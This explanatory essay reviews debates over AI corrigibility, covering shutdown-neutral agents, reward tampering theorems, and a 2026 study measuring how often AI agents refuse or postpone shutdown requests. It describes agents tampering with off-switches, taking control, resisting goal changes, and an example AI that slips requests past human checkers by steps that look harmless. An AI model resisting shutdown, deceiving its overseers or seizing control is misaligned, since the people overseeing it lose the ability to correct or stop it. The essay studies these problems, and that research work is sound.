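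Suppose that a paperclip-making agent will run for either a day or a year (the numbers are illustrative). If it leaves the off-switch alone, there is a 30% chance that it runs for a day and makes 10 paperclips, and a 70% chance that it runs for a year and makes 1,000. Tampering means making one fewer paperclip in either case, but cuts the chance of early shutdown to 1%. An ordinary maximiser tampers, because this raises the expected number of paperclips from 703 to about 989. An agent with Neutrality+ ignores the chance of early shutdown. It leaves the switch alone, because tampering would give it 9 paperclips instead of 10 if it runs for a day, and 999 instead of 1,000 if it runs for a year.

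Thornley's proposal gives an actual preference over trajectories and a theorem about it, which is more than Byrnes offered, but it covers less than corrigibility. If the shutdown switch is already broken and fixing it would mean making one fewer paperclip, the agent will leave it broken by the same comparison. Utility indifference also failed this way. Nor does POST stop the agent from resisting when programmers want to rewrite its goals while it keeps running, because its trajectory has the same length either way. Thornley claims that Neutrality+ keeps agents shutdownable and lets them be useful, and this should be judged as a claim about shutdown.

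An agent with gaps in its preferences may also be vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C. If it gives up A for C, a trader can charge it a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A. It loses nothing if it keeps A. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher who posts on LessWrong as Raelifin, had called this kind of exploitation straightforward. When a critic objected that the pump requires complete preferences, Harms agreed that it works only if the agent can be made to choose between A and C and doesn't reliably pick A.

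In 2024 Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal and tried to define it mathematically through the power of the person the AI serves. Power here roughly means how much what happens depends on what that person wants. Measuring it requires asking what would have happened if the person had wanted something else. This counterfactual lets the definition distinguish the two AIs whose switches nobody touched, because only one of them leaves people with the power to stop it. But an AI could raise its score by changing what people want, so a workable definition also has to prevent this. One of Byrnes's critics cited Harms's attempt as an example of the concreteness that "the humans will remain in control" lacks, but admitted to not having studied it deeply enough to know whether it works.

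### What MIRI had assumed

Byrnes had said that MIRI lacked success because it was looking for a utility function over future states. A commenter, ADifferentAnonymous, checked the papers. The paper on indifference defines reward on histories. Soares and colleagues define utility over the complete history of their small model, which consists of the agent's first action, what it then observes, and its second action. A related paper on interruptibility gives the agent a reward at every step. ADifferentAnonymous suggested that future-state preferences were "a simplification used in thought experiments" and had not limited the research.

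Byrnes admitted that he hadn't read the indifference paper and added a correction to the post. He also used the point to support his argument, saying it was no coincidence that a method without preferences about future states had trouble with reflective stability, which such preferences provide automatically.

ADifferentAnonymous is plainly right about the papers. Soares and colleagues were arguably held back by their requirement that the agent carry on with its normal work exactly as before until someone presses the button. Byrnes's proposal drops that requirement, because his planner accepts fewer paperclips all along to keep people in control. The paper had ruled out such a proposal, but for a different reason from the one he gave.

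Whatever their formulas allow, Byrnes took Yudkowsky and Soares's informal writing as strong evidence that they expect powerful AI to be purely consequentialist over the long term. He pointed to Yudkowsky's image of a paperclip maximiser as a malfunctioning time machine, whose outputs are whatever leads to more paperclips later. He also called the article on fully updated deference "a nice illustration" of how Yudkowsky tends to assume this. At least one other commenter, who had written papers on indifference methods, read Yudkowsky the same way and thought he had restricted his own thinking.

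Another commenter, writing more than three years after the post, objected that Yudkowsky thinks of utility as attaching to whole worlds, including how they unfold, and would see nothing wrong with an AI that wanted diamonds during the age of stars and paperclips afterwards. Byrnes replied that wanting this still counts as a future-state preference by his definition, because it doesn't concern the period when the AI is acting. The commenter then asked why anyone would allow preferences about many future times but exclude the near ones, and called attributing this view to Yudkowsky an extreme strawman.

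The argument resumed under *Foom & Doom 2*, where a commenter went back to Yudkowsky's coherence essay for evidence. Yudkowsky says there that an agent may prefer some particular apples to others, and that the reasoning starts only once the agent has finished stating its preferences. In a hospital example, he stipulates that the administrator cares only about the number of lives saved. The strongest evidence is his discussion of people who value the comfortable feeling of certainty while they make a choice, which is clearly a preference about what happens along the way. He writes that it isn't "mathematically improper to value the emotions we feel while we're deciding". The commenter added that people pay to visit theme parks, and that nobody they knew had ever argued that rational agents care only about the distant future.

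Yudkowsky's essay discusses whether an AI will visibly act against its own goals. Byrnes argued that, by Shah's reasoning, an observer can't see this without assuming something about what the AI wants. So either Yudkowsky was assuming preferences about future states without saying so, which would show how strongly he defaults to them, or the essay is full of errors. The commenter answered that Yudkowsky usually states what the agent cares about, and that where he doesn't, as with the pizza, it is obvious.

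The passage about certainty refutes the claim that Yudkowsky thinks other preferences are impossible or incoherent. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's actual claim that Yudkowsky *seems* to expect pure consequentialism "at least as a strong default". Yudkowsky adds that such feelings may be worth indulging when buying a stuffed animal, but perhaps not when lives or millions of dollars are at stake. This suggests that he expects preferences about the process to matter little when the stakes are high. His "nonwet water" reply to Ngo could support either reading of his view, because a path to an outcome needn't lead to something in the distant future.

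Byrnes remained unconvinced but added a caveat to *Foom & Doom 2*. He wrote that readers who think he has misread Yudkowsky can replace his question about why Yudkowsky and others expect pure consequentialism with "Why might someone expect pure consequentialism?" He later guessed, with low confidence, that Yudkowsky would answer any direct question about utility functions correctly but had not applied the answer to the rest of his thinking about AI risk. Byrnes added that if Yudkowsky had applied it, he had communicated this badly, because a number of his devoted readers came away with the wrong impression.

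The commenter who defended Yudkowsky agreed with Byrnes that advanced AI will probably have mixed preferences, but suspected that Byrnes thought corrigibility was hard only when an AI's preferences were strictly about the far future, and fairly easy otherwise. If MIRI's researchers were considering more than far-future preferences all along and still found corrigibility hard, their failure counts against Byrnes's hopes more than he allowed.

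## Would an AI with mixed preferences stay correctable as it grows more capable?

A more capable AI finds better plans, including better plans for taking control. Critics of Byrnes's sketch doubted that a preference for human control would keep leading the AI to reject those plans.

### How much weight control needs

In the earlier example, the AI chose between seizing control, running a supervised factory and doing nothing, and it picked the factory at any weight on control between about 0.30 and 0.92. Suppose the AI gets cleverer and its paperclip scores rise, while the three plans keep their control scores of 0, 0.95 and 1. The numbers are again only an illustration:

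| Paperclips from seizing control | Paperclips from the supervised factory | Weights at which the AI picks the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 to 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| 12 or more | 0.6 | none |
| 10 | 6 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.977 to 0.999 |

If only the takeover plan improves, the safe range soon disappears. If both plans improve equally, a safe range remains but moves towards 1, so a weight that worked when the AI was weaker eventually becomes too low. A weight of 0.9, for instance, is safe in the first and fourth rows but leads to a takeover in the rest. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* raised a related worry, asking whether an AI that puts enough weight on helpfulness to be safe would still be useful.

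Requiring a minimum score for control, instead of averaging the two scores, would make the AI pick the factory in this example, however many paperclips a takeover would make. Multiplying the scores is less reliable. If the takeover plan scores 12 on paperclips and 0.05 on control, its product is 0.60, just above the original factory's 0.57. The commenter had considered multiplication and expected it to have "undesirable maxima", meaning that the highest-scoring plans would be ones nobody wanted.

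The commenter also asked whether the AI would still prefer plans that made people less likely to press the off-switch. If so, it might take many small steps, none very unhelpful, that together left people powerless. If not, it would presumably keep grabbing resources like any other goal-seeker, and its operators would shut it down. Byrnes has a partial answer to both problems. His planner scores whole plans, so a slow takeover should score as badly as a fast one if the AI can predict where the steps lead. Grabbing resources should also lower a plan's score on "the humans will remain in control". But both answers depend on the AI having an accurate concept of control.

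### Plans that pass the test by mistake

Suppose that one plan in a million passes the AI's learned test for human control even though people would lose control. An AI that considers a thousand plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while an AI that considers ten million will find about ten. If taking control makes more paperclips, the AI will probably choose one of those ten. Requiring a minimum score on the test doesn't rule these plans out, because they meet it.

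The commenter expected something like this from any AI strong enough for a "pivotal act", an action that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Such an AI would have to search so hard for plans that it would probably reach the ones where its concepts fail.

Byrnes answered an earlier version of this objection with the example of Sally, who sincerely wants to save the rainforest and so doesn't want to satisfy her own idea of saving it through a trick. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he complains that people picture such preferences as rules that an AI grudgingly follows while looking for loopholes. He argues that someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts all their intelligence and creativity into being one.

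This is a good answer to the idea of an AI fighting its own conscience. But the ten bad plans above involve no cheating. The AI sincerely picks the best plan according to its own understanding of control, but that understanding is wrong. Byrnes accepts that this can happen, as it could between Sally and Ahmed, and calls it "definitely a problem".

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher who had also defended Yudkowsky's coherence essay against Byrnes, argued in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2* that even a person who embraces a constraint will look for ways to achieve all their other goals without breaking it. The person sees these as clever solutions, though an onlooker may call them loopholes.

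Byrnes had considered a related argument in 2023, when Nate Soares told a story about an AI that designs biology experiments. Its makers have trained it to drop any thought that looks deceptive. The AI notices that long lists of instructions cause delays at the laboratory, but whenever it starts to realize that the delays come from people checking its requests, the training stops the thought. So it restates the problem as an abstract network, solves it with methods it learned for strategy games, and concludes that it should send several small requests first and the big one on a particular weekday. None of the steps looks deceptive, but together they get the request past the people checking it. Soares argued that the usefulness of deceiving the operators is a fact about the world, and that a good general problem-solver will keep discovering it.

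Byrnes thought this AI was bound to fail because it applied its intelligence to the experiments and none to being honest. He argued that an AI that wanted both equally would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people, and would be glad to find them. A commenter replied that training was unlikely to produce such a desire, because "solve this engineering problem" is a definite target, while "don't deceive anyone" rules out a very broad, irregular category of behaviour. The commenter expected that punishing examples of deception would probably leave the AI with reflexive aversions, which it would later treat as obstacles. Byrnes saw no reason the engineering goal must always take priority, but he agreed that punishing deception also punishes getting caught, and said he didn't know how to produce the desire for honesty reliably.

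Byrnes also noted that if designers try to make an AI want to accept correction and get that desire slightly wrong, the AI may refuse to let them fix it. It would then accept changes to the desire only if the desire were already right. He thought this was oversimplified but had some truth in it.

### A theorem about single rewards

Nayebi (2025) raises a more formal difficulty in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Nayebi considers an agent that acts step by step on incomplete information and maximises a single sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. The agent can shut down, after which it gets no reward. It can also tamper with its rewards, replacing all later ones with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. Some states that people regard as catastrophic still give it a small positive reward.

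If ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step and each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the agent can get a total reward of at most 10 by working honestly. After tampering, it gets more than 18 from the steps that follow. Shutting down gives it 0, so even a catastrophe brings more reward than shutting down. Nayebi concludes that no single reward of this kind can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in all such situations.

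The theorem doesn't rule out Byrnes's planner. It concerns an agent that values whatever rewards it will later receive, including rewards it has tampered with. Byrnes's planner would use its current concepts to judge a plan to rewrite its scores, and would rate that plan poorly.

Nayebi's alternative resembles Byrnes's sketch but has stricter rules for combining preferences. The agent has five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that gains on the lower-weighted scores can never outweigh a loss on deference. For instance, the weights could be 10 for deference, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 1 for the task, with the task score kept between −1 and 1. Acting without waiting for a person would then move the deference score from 1 to −1, which subtracts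 20 points from the total, while the agent could gain at most 19 points from truthfulness, caution and the task together.

This works only because the task score has a ceiling. In the paperclip example, the trouble began when the takeover plan's score rose from 1 to 10. Capping the paperclip score at 1 would have kept the safe range the same, but the AI would then see no value in paperclips beyond a certain number.

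Nayebi proves that an agent with these scores is corrigible in a one-round game where it can act at once, wait for a person's decision or turn itself off. If the agent has to learn the scores, its chance of failing in that game is at most a constant times its error, which includes the largest gap between the learned and true scores over every possible course of the game. Byrnes's critics expect a strong search to find exactly the cases where that gap is large. A further theorem bounds the risk for agents that act repeatedly and build other agents. Nayebi says the remaining challenge is the ordinary machine-learning problem of covering enough cases and generalising from them, which the critics find hardest.

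Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Such checks are feasible over a limited number of steps.

### Would the next AI inherit the preference?

Byrnes had said that his AI would reject any plan to build an incorrigible successor, because the plan would score badly on human control. Gillen pointed out that some preferences don't protect against this. An AI that wants more people to be alive will want its successor to want that too, but an AI that objects to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same objection. He compared that objection to disgust at picking up insects, since someone who feels it may be quite happy to find another person, or build a machine, to do the job.

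Byrnes answered that an AI can want the world to continuously keep some property, such as a particular person's having power. A successor that took the power away would frustrate this preference just as much as the AI doing so itself, because the preference is about the world rather than the AI's own conduct. Like "remain in control", it isn't purely about the distant future either. He added that even personal ideals may carry over to successors through a sense of responsibility. For example, he would be a bad friend if he built a robot to murder a friend, even though the robot did the killing.

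Gillen agreed that goals of this kind would pass to successors, though he would call them consequentialist and doubted that they would surprise Yudkowsky. The successor objection is therefore much stronger against rules such as "I must not disable the switch" than against goals such as "the humans will remain in control".

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also defended the personal ideals. He imagined an AI with real integrity whose developers ask it to build a successor that is honest and won't disempower people, and to tell them if it wouldn't really try. He thought the AI would either do the job or say that it wouldn't. He found it bizarre to fully endorse a norm but not pass it on, since one's own future self is a kind of successor. Gillen agreed that this would hold for an AI with all those attitudes, but said that nobody knows how to build the attitudes so that they survive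 large gains in intelligence. Greenblatt replied that developers could test for the attitudes, as long as the AI wasn't scheming to pass the tests, but he still thought there was a substantial chance of catastrophe.

An AI may also change without building anything. Byrnes expects future AIs to keep learning as they work, as people do, and writes that an AI with good intentions at one moment "becomes a different AGI as you run it". (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has abilities as broad as a human's.) Its reward function can correct most mistakes right after they happen, but if the AI builds a new AI or edits its own reward function by mistake, the correction comes too late. The commenter who had asked about weights had a related worry about an AI that tries to improve its rough idea of corrigibility. The AI has to think about how the idea might fail, and those thoughts might break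 the version it already has. The commenter allowed that corrigibility might instead be stable enough for the AI to return to it.

### Three reasons to expect pure consequentialism

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes considers why someone might expect the preferences about future states to prevail eventually. One reason is competition between AIs. Byrnes replies that a single AI could become dominant without being a pure consequentialist.

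Preferences might also compete within a single AI, with those about future states crowding out the others as the AI reflects on what it wants. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated, though he is "a bit uncertain". He objects to talk of "optimization pressure" as if it acted on the AI from outside, because the AI itself does the optimising, and it will optimise for what it wants by methods it is willing to use.

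He gives a mathematical example in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025). An AI that wants both X and Y could get more X if it stopped wanting Y, so one desire might seem bound to erase the other. But let its utility be

log(X) + log(Y)

and suppose it divides its time between them. It does best with an even split, because each extra unit of something it already has plenty of adds less. If it becomes ten times better at producing X, the formula gains a constant, log(10), and the best split is still even. Nor would it delete its desire for Y, since by its current utility a future with almost no Y is terrible.

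The example shows that an AI can stably want two things, but that isn't enough to make it corrigible. X and Y could both be amounts of something in the far future, and Byrnes describes the agent as a consequentialist. Adding logarithms also ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the scores, which, as shown above, lets the takeover plan win once its control score is a little over zero.

The argument from training worries Byrnes most. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, and in the limit that may be an AI that pursues reward by any means available. He says this points to "something real and scary" for the kind of AI he expects, because researchers usually write what he calls "behaviorist" reward functions, which score an AI's actions but not its thoughts. Such functions can't easily distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things", and he expects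 the AI to learn the second.

He thinks human brains offer a solution. In *6 reasons* he describes a part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when a friend seems pleased with them, and also when they merely imagine that the friend would be pleased, so the reward depends on their own thoughts as well as on what the friend sees. He thinks this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. By contrast, if you secretly pressed a reward button each time you saw a robot follow the rules, it would learn to want you to notice it following them.

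An AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal, because changing it would mean fewer cures. People, however, are often content for their values to change. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, which makes people want whatever desires their friends and heroes would admire. He thinks it also explains why people find it natural to defer to someone who dislikes their help, while MIRI finds such deference so unnatural in a machine.

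Byrnes doesn't claim that this solves the problem. Nobody knows how to write Approval Reward into an AI, and an AI wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human society. Approval Reward also makes people want to impress real people in the future, which is itself a preference about future states and gives them some reason to resist change. One commenter reported replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character they chose, and becoming considerably more selfish. Another asked whether an AI might rewrite its approval system or fool people into approving. Byrnes answered that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in AGI, but no proof that it couldn't.

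In 2023 Byrnes wrote up a plan for finding a concept that an AI has learned and making the AI want whatever fits that concept. By 2025 he had grown more sceptical of this approach, and his later work relies more on the reward function that shapes the AI's desires.

### Today's models and the off-switch

Current AI agents usually stop when someone tells them to, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Elliott Thornley, who proposed the POST agents, cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to shut down and looked at what a model did next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, inserting each of six kinds of request at ten points in every task or session, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could stop, postpone, refuse or check a signature to see whether the request came from their trusted operator.

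The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations). Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights anyone can download, did worst, failing in 11.7% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 each failed in at most 1.1% of tests on each of the first two benchmarks and complied every time on SWE-chat.

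Some of the failures occurred because the models couldn't be sure who was asking. In runs where they had no way to check, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23.0%. Obeying every request wouldn't solve the problem, because an outsider could then stop the agent. When Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files that the models read, Gemini obeyed 26 out of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

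Doubt doesn't explain everything. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of all the non-compliant responses there, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Another model, Kimi K3, took a warning that its budget was running out as a reason to finish the repair quickly. This looks a little like the MIRI picture of shutdown as one more obstacle to a goal. But a model's stated reason may not be its real one, and on SWE-bench just over half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. The tests also cover only stopping on request, not whether a model would mend a broken switch or let people change its goals.

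The low rates would not reassure Byrnes much. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that language models get their abilities mainly by imitating human writing, and that they pick up human-like desires and habits in the same way. He expects the dangerous AIs to be "brain-like", meaning that they would learn by the same kinds of methods as human brains and get their desires from a reward function, without imitating human writing. A language model's good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of how those AIs would behave.

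He also doubts that language models can become AGI. This looks like the weaker part of his case, given how fast they have kept improving, but his warning doesn't depend on it. If they do become AGI, he expects it to be because developers have relied more on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and let the models keep learning as they work, which would remove much of what makes them safe today. Greenblatt instead expects developers to move gradually from one kind of system to the other, perhaps using language models as components, and thinks many of today's safety techniques would carry over.
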